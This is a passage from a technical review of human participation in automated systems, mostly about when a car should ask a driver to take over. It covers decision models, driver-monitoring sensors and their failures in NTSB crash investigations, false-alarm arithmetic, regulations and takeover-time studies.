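A precondition determines only whether the machine may ask a person, not whether asking is better than letting the machine handle the problem alone. That depends on how likely the person is to succeed and how bad each outcome would be. *Reasoning about Human Participation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Cámara, Moreno and Garlan, 2015) offers a way to calculate whether asking is better, using the same three groups of human factors.

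The case study is an industrial program that collects data from sensors on equipment such as wind towers and solar panels. Computers called processor nodes poll the devices. When new devices join the network and the active nodes are full, either the software or an operator can add another node. The software does this quickly and raises capacity by 80 data requests per second, but it can attach only the new devices. An operator can also redistribute the existing devices, which raises capacity by 150 requests per second but takes longer and may fail. If the strategy involves the operator, the system sends a text message, waits 50 seconds, and uses the automatic method if the operator has not succeeded by then.

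Cámara and colleagues model the choice as a stochastic multiplayer game, in which players take turns and chance can affect the result of a move. One player is the system, including its operator. The other is the environment, which they treat as an opponent. The system scores points on each turn, with 80 per cent of the weight on speed and 20 per cent on keeping the number of active nodes low. For example, if it handles 75 per cent of the maximum data rate with half its nodes active, it scores 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7. A program called a model checker works out the highest total that the system can guarantee over 200 turns, whatever the opponent does. In this case study the environment only advances the clock, so the game amounts to a decision under uncertainty.

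The model treats the operator's opportunity as yes or no, because the system may ask only an operator who is on site and not busy. Willingness and capability are numbers between 0 and 1, and their product is the chance of success. Willingness falls linearly as stress rises from 0 to 10. Capability equals the operator's training level for training between 0.4 and 0.8, but the model raises it to 1 above that range and cuts it to a third below it. An operator with a stress level of 2 and training of 0.7 therefore has a willingness of 0.8 and a capability of 0.7, which gives a 0.56 chance of success.

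Averaged over all combinations of stress and training, the results were as follows.

| Policy | Average total utility |
|---|---|
| Always automatic | 112.75 |
| Always ask the operator first | 114.66 |
| Choose the better option in each state | 118.17 |

Asking first was better in about 45 per cent of the combinations. It was never worthwhile at stress levels above 8 or for operators with training below 0.4.

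Cámara and colleagues report an average improvement of 8.93, or nearly 8 per cent, over either method. That figure is the average gap between the better and the worse option in each state, so it measures the gain over a system that always chooses wrongly. The gain is 5.42 (4.8 per cent) over always acting automatically and 3.51 (3.1 per cent) over always asking. These gains are about half the reported figure, but they are still useful for a rule that requires only two facts about the operator.

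The numbers also depend on formulas chosen by the researchers, who had not yet run live experiments with people. In those formulas, an unstressed operator's chance of success jumps from 0.13 to 0.40 as training passes 0.4, so the system predictably stops asking below that point. The averages also weight every combination of stress and training equally, whereas a real control room might have only well-trained staff and gain much more from asking them.

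When several people could help, a rule that maximises success will keep choosing the best-trained operator until stress makes that person a worse choice than a colleague. Ignatius (2024), in *Self-adaptation in Human-in-the-Loop Cyber-Physical Systems using digital twins*, addresses this problem by building three principles of distributive justice into the allocation of tasks between people and machines.

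### A worked example for the car

The same reasoning applies to a takeover, although the stakes are different. A failed request in the car uses up time and road, whereas one in the sensor network reduces data capacity for a minute.

The figures in this example are illustrative, not measured. Suppose a driver has a 0.9 chance of having the opportunity to take over, a 0.8 chance of being willing, and a 0.95 chance of being capable. If the three are independent, the chance of a successful takeover is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.684, and the chance of failure is 0.316.

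Let S be the cost of making a safe stop immediately, and F the cost of a failed takeover, including whatever stop or crash follows. If a successful takeover costs nothing, asking has an expected cost of 0.316 × F. Asking is better than stopping when

0.316 × F < S, or F < 3.2 × S (approximately).

So the car should ask the driver to take over only if a failed takeover is less than about 3.2 times as bad as a safe stop. If failure is ten times as bad, the driver has to succeed more than 90 per cent of the time to justify the request, and if it is a hundred times as bad, more than 99 per cent.

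The quality of the fallback plan affects when the car may ask. If the car can stop just as safely after a failed request as before it, F is close to S and asking is almost always right. If the ten seconds take the car past the last hard shoulder, F rises steeply. The same calculation can be used to compare improvements. An alert that raised willingness from 0.8 to 0.95 would lift the limit from 3.2 stops to 5.3, whereas perfect capability would lift it only to 3.6.

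The car can reduce the uncertainty before it asks by checking for opportunity, which is partly observable. If it confirms the opportunity, the 0.9 becomes 1, the chance of success rises to 0.76, and the limit becomes 4.2 stops. If the check fails, the car should not ask.

### Are the three factors independent?

The three factors are probably not independent. A tired driver is both less willing and less capable, so multiplying the two probabilities as if they were unrelated could mislead. The three factors fail in 10, 20 and 5 per cent of cases. If those failures never coincide, they add up to 35 per cent and the chance of success is 0.65. If they coincide as much as possible, the total is 20 per cent and the chance is 0.80. The limit therefore lies between 2.9 and 5 stops, however the factors are related. If the figures for each factor are accurate, independence is a tolerable assumption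 about the average.

Average values predict the overall success rate much better than they predict a particular driver's. Suppose half of all drivers are rested, with willingness 0.95 and capability 1, and half are tired, with willingness 0.65 and capability 0.9. The averages are still 0.8 and 0.95. With opportunity at 0.9 for both groups, a rested driver succeeds 85.5 per cent of the time and a tired one about 53 per cent. The overall rate is 69 per cent, almost the same as the rate calculated from the averages, but the limit is 6.9 stops for the rested driver and 2.1 for the tired one.

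If a failed takeover is as bad as four stops, a car that has only the averages across all drivers never requests a takeover and stops every time. A car that can distinguish rested drivers from tired ones requests takeovers from the rested drivers and stops for the tired ones, which reduces the average harm to the equivalent of 0.79 of a stop. Designers should therefore spend less effort on refining the product of the separate estimates and more on detecting whether the driver is rested or tired. Where possible, they should also measure how often whole takeovers succeed under different conditions, so that they don't have to multiply estimates.

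*Flip-Team* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) extends this kind of calculation to control that can pass back and forth many times. It assigns the person and the machine one shared cost. While the machine is in control and is not yielding it, the person should override it when the expected saving is at least h/p, where h is the cost of taking over, such as the mental effort, and p is the chance that the override succeeds. If h = 2, the saving must be at least 2.5 when overrides succeed 80 per cent of the time, and at least 4 when they succeed half the time. The machine can also yield control, which makes the transfer certain but adds a cost of its own.

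This gives designers an explicit threshold, whereas many earlier methods relied on rules of thumb. However, p only describes what happens after the person has decided to act, when a slow interface might still block the override. The model does not account for a driver who never looks up. Banik and Hovakimyan demonstrated the method on simple mathematical systems, including a lane-tracking task, so it has not yet been tested with real drivers.

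### Controllers that warn the person in advance

All these calculations start once the car has detected a problem. *Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems* (Li, Sadigh and colleagues, 2014) addresses the earlier question of which situations should trigger a request, and how to recognise them in time. Its method computes the triggering event, which Gil and colleagues leave to the designer's judgement.

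The method belongs to controller synthesis, in which software derives a controller automatically from a formal specification. The designer specifies assumptions about the surroundings and what the system must guarantee under them, in a logic that can express "always", "next" and "eventually". Sometimes no fully automatic controller can meet the specification, because other road users could behave in a way that makes failure unavoidable. In those cases, Li and colleagues' algorithm finds the moves by which the surroundings could force a failure, and has the car warn the driver when one of them occurs.

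They set four criteria for the result:

- *Monitoring*: the controller decides whether it needs the person from what it has observed so far, without relying on predictions.
- *Minimally intervening*: it calls on the person as little as possible.
- *Prescient*: it gives the warning at least T steps before any possible failure, where T is the person's response time.
- *Conditionally correct*: it drives correctly until the warning and for T − 1 steps afterwards.

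The algorithm builds a graph of all the ways the surroundings could force a failure. It removes every state fewer than T steps from failure, since a warning there would come too late. In the remaining graph, it looks for the set of moves with the lowest total penalty whose removal would break every path from the start to a failure. Each move in that set triggers a warning. The penalty is higher if the warning comes long before the possible failure, because the person then has to drive for longer. It is lower if the surroundings have many other legal moves, because the dangerous one is then less likely. For simplicity, the method treats all legal moves as equally probable.

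In the main example, car A has to follow car B along a road divided into ten squares. Car A can see two squares ahead if nothing blocks its view. A third car, C, can pull in between them and block A's view of B. No automatic controller can prevent this. With T = 1, the algorithm identifies three opening moves by B and C that should trigger a warning. If none of them happens, the controller is guaranteed to keep B in view.

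The proof is valid only if every possible failure lies at least T steps from the start. In this example, C can cut car A off in two steps. Li and colleagues cite reaction times of 1 to 2.5 seconds, from a 1982 report on how drivers respond to things on the road. If each step lasts one second, the ten seconds that Gil and colleagues allow would make T equal to 10, and no algorithm can give ten steps' warning of something that may happen in two. A driver who is reading email cannot respond in time to hazards of this kind, so either the driver must already be watching the road or the car must handle them alone. The car can give enough warning of the end of a motorway, because the map shows it minutes ahead.

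Li and colleagues also assume, without guaranteeing it, that the driver takes over in time, and leave more complex models of the driver to later work. Their controller has no fallback plan, so its proof of correctness stops applying T − 1 steps after the warning. An engineer using the method would have to add a fallback. To return control to the car, they suggest that it keep monitoring and alert the driver when it reaches a state from which it can again guarantee correct driving.

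Later work loosens the assumption about the person. In *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting with Human Operators*, Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues (2015) allow for uncertain and imperfect operators. Their example is a drone that watches a road network with help from a remote operator. Seshia and colleagues, who include two of the researchers behind the 2014 method, argue that engineers should infer models of people from observed behaviour. They also want verification to give quantitative results, because a yes or no hides much of the risk when a person is involved.

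*Maximal Adaptation, Minimal Guidance* (Gitelson, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of requests by making the machine more flexible. In the demonstration, a robot arm and a person take turns to place or remove blocks on a grid of nine cells, and neither knows the other's goal. The robot has to keep returning to arrangements in which at least four cells are full and no two full cells are neighbours. It keeps a family of strategies open, where a conventional method would fix one in advance, and switches to one that fits the person's moves. If the person is filling a diagonal, for example, the robot works towards an arrangement that includes it. The robot asks for something, such as the removal of a particular block, only when the person's moves leave it no way to make progress.

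The robot is certain to achieve its task if the person eventually follows its requests. This condition is weaker than requiring a response within T steps, and it suits a shared workbench, where a delay does little harm. For a car approaching the end of a motorway, "eventually" may be too late. The robot first looks for a way to adapt and asks the person only when it finds none. A car facing a closed lane could usefully do the same, looking for another route before it disturbs the driver, as long as it keeps enough time in reserve for the request and the fallback plan.

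## Sensing whether the person is ready

The precondition for the takeover at the edge of the city is that the driver's attention is high, but no sensor measures attention. A car can measure where the driver is looking, whether their hands are on the wheel, and perhaps their heart rate. Software estimates from these signals whether the driver is ready, and any precondition that requires high attention relies on that estimate.

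### How signals become an estimate

The simplest signal is steering torque, the twisting force that the driver applies to the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the sensor in a Tesla Model S that crashed in 2016 could register just the weight of the driver's hands. The board calls measuring torque a "surrogate means" of judging engagement, since hands on a wheel do not show where the driver is looking. A touch sensor in the rim can detect a grip too light to produce torque, but it also measures only the hands.

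Cameras come closer to what the designer wants. Ford's 2022 Mustang Mach-E has a Level 2 feature called BlueCruise, and in its hands-free mode a camera checks the driver's eyes and the hands can rest. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes how it works:

1. A camera on top of the steering column films the driver's face.
2. Software works out the direction of gaze from the eyes and the position of the head.
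3. It assigns the gaze to a zone, such as the windscreen, the instrument cluster, the central screen, a side window or a footwell. Only the windscreen counts as attentive.
4. A timer runs while the gaze is in any other zone. After five seconds, the software classifies the driver as distracted and gives a warning.
5. If the driver looks at the windscreen for as little as 0.2 seconds, the timer usually returns to zero.

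If the driver is looking at the instrument cluster, the car shows a message there and sounds a chime three seconds later. It gives both at once if the driver is looking anywhere else. If the driver still does not look up, the car adds a continuous sound and a warning the driver can feel, and finally brakes to 10 kilometres per hour or to a stop. At 120 kilometres per hour, the car covers 167 metres before the first warning.

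Physiological signals might reveal more about the driver's mental state. In *Survey on Human-Vehicle Interactions and AI Collaboration for Optimal Decision-Making*, Muzahid, Zhao and Wang (2024) describe interfaces that use heart rate and electroencephalography (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity, to adapt to a driver's workload and attention. Typically, software extracts features from a short stretch of signal, such as the average heart rate, and compares them with examples from people in a known state. In *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Rauffet (2021) combined physiological signals with data on operators' behaviour to classify their mental workload during a simulated surveillance task. However, measuring workload does not establish whether someone is ready to drive. Someone absorbed in a phone game may be working hard, but their heart rate does not show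 what they are working on.

| Sensor | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Steering torque | Twisting force on the wheel | A weight on the wheel can pass for a hand, and a light grip may not register |
| Touch sensor | Contact with the rim | The driver can hold the wheel and read a phone |
| Eye and head camera | Direction of gaze | A phone can sit in line with the road, and sunglasses or a hat can hide the eyes |
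| Heart rate or EEG | Bodily signs of effort or fatigue | The effort may have nothing to do with driving |

### Looking and understanding

Even a perfect gaze sensor can establish only where a driver's eyes are pointing. To take over safely, the driver has to notice, for example, a lorry in the next lane, understand that it is about to pull out, and realise that the car will not deal with it. The last step can fail even when the first two succeed. The NTSB cites research by Victor and others (2018) in which drivers saw a hazard coming but expected the automation to respond.

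Gaze is therefore much better evidence against readiness than for it. A driver who has spent the last ten seconds looking at a screen cannot know what the traffic did in that time, but a driver who has been facing forward may have missed it too. A designer can use the camera to rule a driver out, but needs more evidence to conclude that a driver is ready, such as the pattern of glances over the past half-minute or a response to a prompt. The confirmation in the takeover task helps, although a driver can turn the wheel without having seen the lorry.

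### Why half the alarms can be false

Suppose that a driver is inattentive in 5 per cent of checks, and that the monitor is right 95 per cent of the time whether the driver is attentive or not. In 1,000 checks, the average results are:

| | Driver inattentive | Driver attentive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 47.5 | 47.5 | 95 |
| No alarm | 2.5 | 902.5 | 905 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Half the alarms are false because the driver is attentive in 19 of every 20 checks, and even a small error rate in those checks produces as many false alarms as true ones. The monitor is much more reliable when it raises no alarm, since the driver is then inattentive in only 2.5 of 905 cases, or about 0.3 per cent.

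These figures change with the driver's job. A fallback-ready user at Level 3 may look away. If this person is inattentive in 60 per cent of checks, about 97 per cent of the same monitor's alarms are correct, but the driver is inattentive in 7 per cent of the cases where the monitor is silent. If a monitor validated on supervising drivers were reused at Level 3, a driver it passed would be about 26 times as likely to be unready.

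More frequent checks also produce more false alarms. At one check a minute, the supervising driver gets about three false alarms an hour. At the same error rate, one check a second would produce 171 an hour, and few drivers would leave the system on.

One way to reduce false alarms is to require stronger evidence before sounding the alarm. If a stricter threshold cuts the false-alarm rate for attentive drivers to 1 per cent but catches only 80 per cent of inattentive ones, about four in five alarms are correct. However, the monitor then misses an inattentive driver in 10 of every 1,000 checks, compared with 2.5 before.

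Escalating warnings offer a better compromise, because a warning can be weak when the evidence is weak. Suppose that ignoring an inattentive driver causes 10 units of harm, a needless chime causes 1 and a needless stop on the motorway causes 90. If each response fully prevents the harm from inattention, a chime is worthwhile when the chance of inattention is above 1 in 11, and a stop when it is above 90 per cent. One alarm from the monitor puts that chance at 50 per cent, which justifies the chime but not the stop. If the monitor's errors are independent, a second alarm raises the chance to 95 per cent, which justifies the stop.

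False alarms in the two stages are often not independent. If sunglasses cause the first, they will probably cause the second, and the chance stays near 50 per cent. The second stage should therefore use different evidence. The driver's reaction to the chime is a good source, because an attentive driver can respond by touching the wheel.

### Crashes in which the supervisor was not supervising

In 2016, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, a Level 2 feature, hit a semitrailer crossing its path near Williston, Florida, and the driver died. The car monitored the driver by sensing torque on the steering wheel, which showed occasional contact but not whether the driver was watching the road. Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car detected torque from the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds, about 1 per cent of that time. The NTSB found that the car had shown the message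 "Hold Steering Wheel" seven times and followed it with a chime six times, but never reached the second, louder chime. Above 45 miles per hour (72 kilometres per hour), the design allowed between one and five minutes without hands on the wheel before the first message, and each touch could restart the sequence. Tesla later shortened this period.

A similar crash killed a Tesla driver in Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019. NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* confirms that Autopilot was engaged. According to preliminary data that Truckinginfo reported, the driver had switched it on about ten seconds before the impact, and the car detected no hands on the wheel for almost all of the last eight seconds. That reading does not show where the driver was looking.

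The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had a camera pointing at its operator. The camera recorded her looking down, towards a phone that was streaming a television show, from about six seconds before the impact until about one second before. The car's software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact but failed to predict her path. Nothing in the car responded to the operator's inattention, and the NTSB found that Uber rarely reviewed such footage afterwards. According to SouthGATV's *Feds blame distracted test driver in Uber self-driving car death*, the operator looked away for 34 per cent of the trip, and an alert operator would have had two to four seconds to react. A live monitor with Ford's five-second limit would have warned the operator about one second before the impact, when she was already looking up, while a three-second limit would have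 warned her about three seconds before it.

Two crashes in early 2024 involved a monitor that tracked the driver's eyes. In one, in San Antonio, Texas, a Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary Honda at 120 kilometres per hour, killing the Honda's driver. The Mach-E's driver spent four of the last five seconds looking at the central screen, in glances of 1.4, 1.6 and 1 second. Between and after these glances, he looked at the road for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. Each look at the road was long enough to reset the monitor's timer, but the NTSB concluded that it was too short for him to recognise the hazard. The monitor classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence. It had warned him 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, and the NTSB calculates that he looked away from the road for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

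Eight days later in Philadelphia, another Mach-E in hands-free mode hit two stationary cars at 117 kilometres per hour, in a work zone with a limit of 72, killing both of their drivers. This time the monitor recorded the Mach-E driver's gaze as on the road for all of the last five seconds, with high confidence. A still image shows her holding a dark object near the top of the steering wheel. Investigators sat a volunteer in the same position with a phone, and the monitor classified his gaze as "Front Windshield" whenever he looked at the phone. The driver was also impaired by alcohol, and Ford had not designed the monitor to detect impairment.

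Neither Ford Mach-E braked. Above 65 miles per hour (105 kilometres per hour), the car's cruise control ignores vehicles that its sensors have never detected moving, because Ford wanted to avoid sudden braking for signs and bridges. This design reduced false alarms but missed more real hazards, so the driver's attention mattered most when the car approached a stopped vehicle at high speed.

Regulators were still investigating related problems in late 2026. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) describes a congressman's letter about 43 videos that appear to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas. He asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, whether it had tested the cars' safeguards with a covered camera, sunglasses or a hat. NHTSA was also investigating Comma's add-on device, which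 gives older cars hands-free driving. TechRadar's *The NHTSA investigates Comma’s self-driving kit after a string of crashes* puts the toll at five crashes and three deaths.

Early reports can wrongly attribute a crash to poor supervision. In June 2026, a Tesla reportedly using driver assistance hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a woman (The Straits Times, *Tesla crash under investigation in US*, 2026). The NTSB has since found that the driver had pressed the accelerator to the floor and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

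### What reminders change

Crash reports show that drivers can respond to a warning without resuming supervision. The Williston driver kept satisfying the steering-wheel torque sensor. In Philadelphia, the driver got a warning 26 seconds before the crash, and the car recorded her eyes on the road three seconds later. Crash reports cannot show how often monitoring works, because they don't include drivers who looked up in time to avoid a crash.

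Studies of ordinary driving suggest the same. In one cited by the NTSB, Mueller and others (2025) followed drivers using a Level 2 system that required hands on the wheel. The drivers got a first hands-off warning every 3.2 miles (5.1 kilometres) on average, or roughly every two and a half minutes at 120 kilometres per hour. If the warnings had taught them to keep their hands on the wheel, the warnings would have become rare. However, the average does not show whether the warnings shortened each lapse, and a reminder that ends a lapse after a few seconds is still useful.

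Better automation seems to make the task harder. The board also cites Reagan and others (2025), who found that drivers engaged in considerably more unrelated activities when using a later system, which steered for longer stretches, than when using an earlier one from the same manufacturer. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024) surveyed owners of three makes and found that 12 to 52 per cent, depending on the make, were comfortable treating their Level 2 car as fully self-driving.

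None of these findings is a crash rate, which would require a full count of crashes and the distance driven with the system on. The US federal database doesn't provide a reliable crash count. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum, and the NTSB concludes that the database probably misses other crashes too. In 2017, the board asked NHTSA to make manufacturers report the miles as well. In 2026, the board closed that recommendation, judging that NHTSA had not acceptably carried it out. Even with both numbers, a fair comparison would have to account for road type, because people use these systems mostly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than other roads.

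### The case for monitored supervision

The best argument for supervised automation is that a crash requires both the car and the driver to fail. Suppose that a person driving manually misses 50 of every 1,000 hazards. With automation, the same person pays less attention and would miss 300, but the car handles all but one. If the failures are independent, the car and driver together miss 0.3 hazards per 1,000. In this example, automation would prevent most crashes even though it makes the driver far less attentive.

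The argument depends on whether the car can handle the hazard. Ford told investigators that it would not expect automatic emergency braking of this generation to respond to a stationary vehicle in conditions like those of the two crashes. The car helps very little with such a hazard, so the driver and car together miss 300 in 1,000, six times as many as the manual driver. A monitor that reduced inattention to 5 per cent would eliminate the extra misses. The monitor is therefore most valuable for hazards the car cannot handle, and a designer should test it on those first.

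The crashes also suggest that an attentive supervisor can succeed. The NTSB found that both Ford drivers had enough opportunity to see the hazard and steer away, and that an attentive operator in Tempe would probably have avoided the pedestrian or reduced the impact. In San Antonio, the car in front of the Mach-E changed lanes and missed the Honda. Ford's monitor failed for specific reasons that engineers can correct. The board still considers it better than torque sensing alone and did not ask Ford to withdraw hands-free driving.

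It did, however, argue that designs which keep the driver involved are better than warnings, citing decades of research on how poorly people monitor automation. That seems right, because a camera can detect when a driver looks away, but not when a driver is watching the road and trusting the car to brake. The case for monitored supervision is good where the car rarely needs help, but weak where the design relies on the driver to handle a whole class of hazards.

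### What the rules require

In countries that apply UN Regulation 171, in force since 2024, Level 2 systems can be approved only if they monitor the driver's engagement and warn a disengaged driver. The European Union has separately required distraction warning systems in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. These systems must track the driver's gaze during manual driving as well as partial automation.

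The standards of Euro NCAP, a safety rating programme, have no legal force, but manufacturers need to meet them to earn top ratings. The NTSB compares the Mach-E's monitor with the Euro NCAP protocol of October 2025.

| Behaviour | 2022 Mach-E | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Warning after 5 seconds | Warning after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | No limit | Detection when they total 10 seconds within 30 |
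| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Phone at the top of the wheel | Counts as looking at the road | Monitor must detect it |

The San Antonio driver's 14 to 20 seconds of looking away would have exceeded the ten-second limit, unless he looked at the road for two seconds during that time. The Philadelphia driver's phone was probably in a position that the protocol covers.

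The United States has no performance standard for driver monitoring. In March 2026, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require all new Level 2 cars to have monitors that can add up short glances, tell whether the driver is looking at the road or at a phone held in front of it, and warn sooner. The NTSB can only make recommendations, and NHTSA was still researching test methods when the report came out.

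### A precondition that a sensor can check

With these limits, a designer can replace "attention is high" with a testable condition. For the approach to the city, the car could require that the driver has looked at the road continuously for the last two seconds, has looked away for less than ten of the last 30 seconds, and is not holding a phone.

The precondition also needs an "unknown" value besides true and false. When sunglasses or a hand blocks the camera, it gives no reading, and software that treats this as "no distraction detected" will judge a sleeping driver ready. The car should treat unknown as not ready and prompt the driver to clear the camera's view while there is still time for the fallback plan.

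The 30-second test suits a supervising driver, who should pass it at any moment. To pass, a fallback-ready user who has been reading for the past half-minute would have to watch the road for more than 20 seconds, at least twice as long as Gil and colleagues allow for the whole takeover. Shortening the test to the two-second look would fit their limit, but a driver who has barely begun to take in the traffic would then pass too.

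## Asking the person to take over: messages and time

A driver monitor can only determine whether a request to take over has a chance of succeeding. The request itself is a series of messages and responses, and the car keeps moving throughout. In ten seconds it travels 361 metres at 130 kilometres per hour, or 167 metres at 60. The designer has to decide which messages the car gives the driver, in what order and how forcefully, and how long the exchange may take.

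### Three kinds of action

Gil and colleagues sort the steps of a collaborative task into three kinds. Preparatory actions bring the driver and the cabin into the state the precondition requires. Core actions carry out the task itself. Feedback actions tell the driver what the car is doing or is about to do. The table lists the actions of T6, the takeover at the edge of the city, in the order the prototype follows.

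| Action | Kind | Started by | Attention | Signal in the prototype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the driver to move to the driver's seat | Preparatory | Car | High | Speech, highlighted text and an icon |
| Ask the driver to pay attention | Preparatory | Car | High | Speech, highlighted text and an icon |
| Ask the driver to take the wheel | Preparatory | Car | High | Speech, highlighted text and an icon |
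| Turn down the radio | Preparatory | Car | Low | Text |
| Announce the takeover | Core | Car | High | Speech, highlighted text and an icon |
| Confirm the takeover | Core | Driver | Slight | Turning the wheel or pressing the brake |
| Transfer control | Core | Car | Low | Text |
| Report the new driving mode | Feedback | Car | Slight | Beep and text |

A preparatory action runs only if its condition fails, so a driver who is already watching the road with both hands on the wheel hears nothing before the announcement. The core and feedback actions run in a fixed order, but preparatory actions can interrupt at any point, so Gil and colleagues (2020) draw them in a separate diagram.

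### Matching the signal to the attention needed

The middle columns of the table come from a grid whose axes are who starts the action and how much attention it demands. The two vary independently, so a message from the car might be one the driver can safely miss, such as a note about the radio, or one the driver must not miss.

A high-attention action requires the driver to be fully conscious of it, a slight-attention action requires moderate attention, and a low-attention action takes only a small effort to notice. When the car starts the action, it uses speech with highlighted text for high attention, a beep with text for slight attention, and text alone for low attention. When the driver starts it, the driver uses a button or voice command for high attention, pressure on the wheel or pedals for slight attention, and a gesture that the camera recognises for low attention.

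In the 2020 paper, the designer first chooses a type of signal for each cell of the grid, such as synthetic speech, and then a device that can produce it, such as the car's loudspeakers. A team can therefore change the hardware without reconsidering how urgent each message is. The devices also include a vibrating steering wheel and seat.

Speech is slow, and the prototype uses it for every high-attention message. Suppose each message takes two seconds. A driver who is in the right seat but reading needs one prompt to look up, another to take the wheel, and then the announcement. Together these take six seconds of the ten-second limit. One message, "Take the wheel and drive", could replace all three. Separate prompts make more sense when the driver has failed only one condition.

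### A loop that needs a clock

Gil and colleagues' execution model, which determines the next action, puts the precondition check and the preparatory actions in a loop, so the car asks for whatever is missing and checks again. A sleeping driver never meets the condition of high attention, so without a time limit the car would keep asking until the motorway ended. The model therefore checks the task's constraints during the preparation and the task, and the car carries out the fallback plan if the driver violates one.

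The clock on a takeover request should start at the first prompt and run until the driver has control. A separate limit on each prompt would not solve the problem, because the car could start a new prompt whenever the last one expired. Restarting the clock whenever the driver looked up would also fail, because a driver who kept glancing between the road and a phone could postpone the fallback plan indefinitely.

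In the model's last step, the car returns to autonomous mode, whether the task succeeded or the fallback plan ran. This suits tasks in which the person only supplies information or makes a decision, but it is wrong for a takeover. A car built exactly to the model would give the driver control at the edge of the city and then immediately take it back. Gil and colleagues clearly did not intend this, since T6 ends with the driver in control. After a takeover the car should remain in manual mode, and after an emergency stop it should stay where it is until someone decides what to do next.

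### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest synthesis of the older evidence, covering 129 experiments published between 2000 and 2018, with 4,556 participants in total. It defines takeover time as the time from the request, or from the critical event if there was no request, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average across 520 sets of results was 2.72 seconds. The group averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

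To isolate the effect of each factor, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment.

| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 seconds |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 seconds |
| Eyes closed before the request | +1.19 seconds |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 seconds |
| Visual task without a handheld device | +0.29 seconds |
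| A request that the driver can anticipate | −0.54 seconds |
| A request instead of none | −0.58 seconds |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 second |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual request alone | −1.41 seconds |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and visual requests each come from five or fewer studies. Age had no consistent effect.

The effect of the time budget suggests that many drivers respond more slowly when they have more time because they use it to check the mirrors or adjust their position before they take control. A long takeover time can therefore be a sign of a careful driver, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that designers should not necessarily aim for a short one.

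The average response times may be misleading because participants got faster with practice. In most of the experiments, each participant experienced several conditions, whereas the owner of a reliable car might go months without a request to take over. That owner's response time may be closer to participants' slower first attempts than to the average.

Zhang and colleagues also fitted an equation that predicts the average takeover time, T, from the circumstances. For a driver of a Level 3 car who is reading a handheld phone in traffic and receives an audible request with a ten-second budget, it gives

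ln T = 1.062 + 0.285 (Level 3) − 0.213 (sound) + 0.098 (visual task) + 0.231 (handheld device) − 0.219 (medium urgency) + 0.182 (other traffic) = 1.426,

so T is about 4.2 seconds. For a supervising driver at Level 2 with the same request and traffic but no phone, the equation gives about 2.3 seconds. At 130 kilometres per hour, the difference is 69 metres.

Nearly all the experiments used simulators, where a slow response cannot hurt anyone, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than the exact times. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* gives an average response time of only 1.14 seconds for 1,143 cases reported by four manufacturers. Those drivers were probably testers who were watching the road, so their times are a poor guide to how quickly someone absorbed in a phone would respond.

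*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) points out that in everyday driving, many drivers at Level 2 take over on their own initiative. These takeovers have no request from which to measure a takeover time, so the study measures the time from the driver's first action to the system's disengagement. Even a well-designed request therefore covers only some of the takeovers that supervising drivers have to make.

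### Why the average is the wrong figure

A time budget equal to the average takeover time would be too short for a large share of drivers. In one experiment the review cites, older drivers who had been reading took over in 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. Takeover times usually have a long tail of slow responses. If the times in this group follow a log-normal distribution, which has such a tail, the shares of drivers who need longer than a given time are as follows.

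| Time available for the first response | Drivers who need longer |
|---|---|
| 4.3 seconds (the average) | 42 per cent |
| 7 seconds | 8 per cent |
| 10 seconds | 1.2 per cent |
| 13 seconds | 0.2 per cent |

At a rate of 1.2 per cent, a million takeovers would include 12,000 late responses. Allowing 13 seconds instead of ten would prevent most of them but still leave about 2,000.

The real tail is probably longer, because drivers who never respond have no takeover time and so are left out of the published averages. Zhang and colleagues' range also understates the spread among individual drivers, because each of the 520 values is an average or a median for a group. They decline to derive a safe time budget from their data, since crashes may depend on extreme cases such as a driver who has fallen asleep. A designer can use the average to compare two alerts, but should set the time budget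 from the slow end of the distribution and rely on the fallback plan for anyone who doesn't take over in time.

### From touching the wheel to driving well

Researchers also disagree about when a takeover ends. Some count it as complete when the driver's hands return to the wheel or the driver presses a button. Others wait for the first conscious input, commonly defined as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10 per cent. The review favours the second definition, partly because the time drivers take to get their hands and feet ready hardly changes between situations, and these movements may be largely reflex.

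In *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), 37 participants had 4, 8 or 12 seconds to press a red button on the steering wheel while a countdown ran. In each drive, a slow vehicle such as a tractor appeared ahead. Pressing the button shows that the driver accepts control, but the driver may not yet have noticed the slow vehicle.

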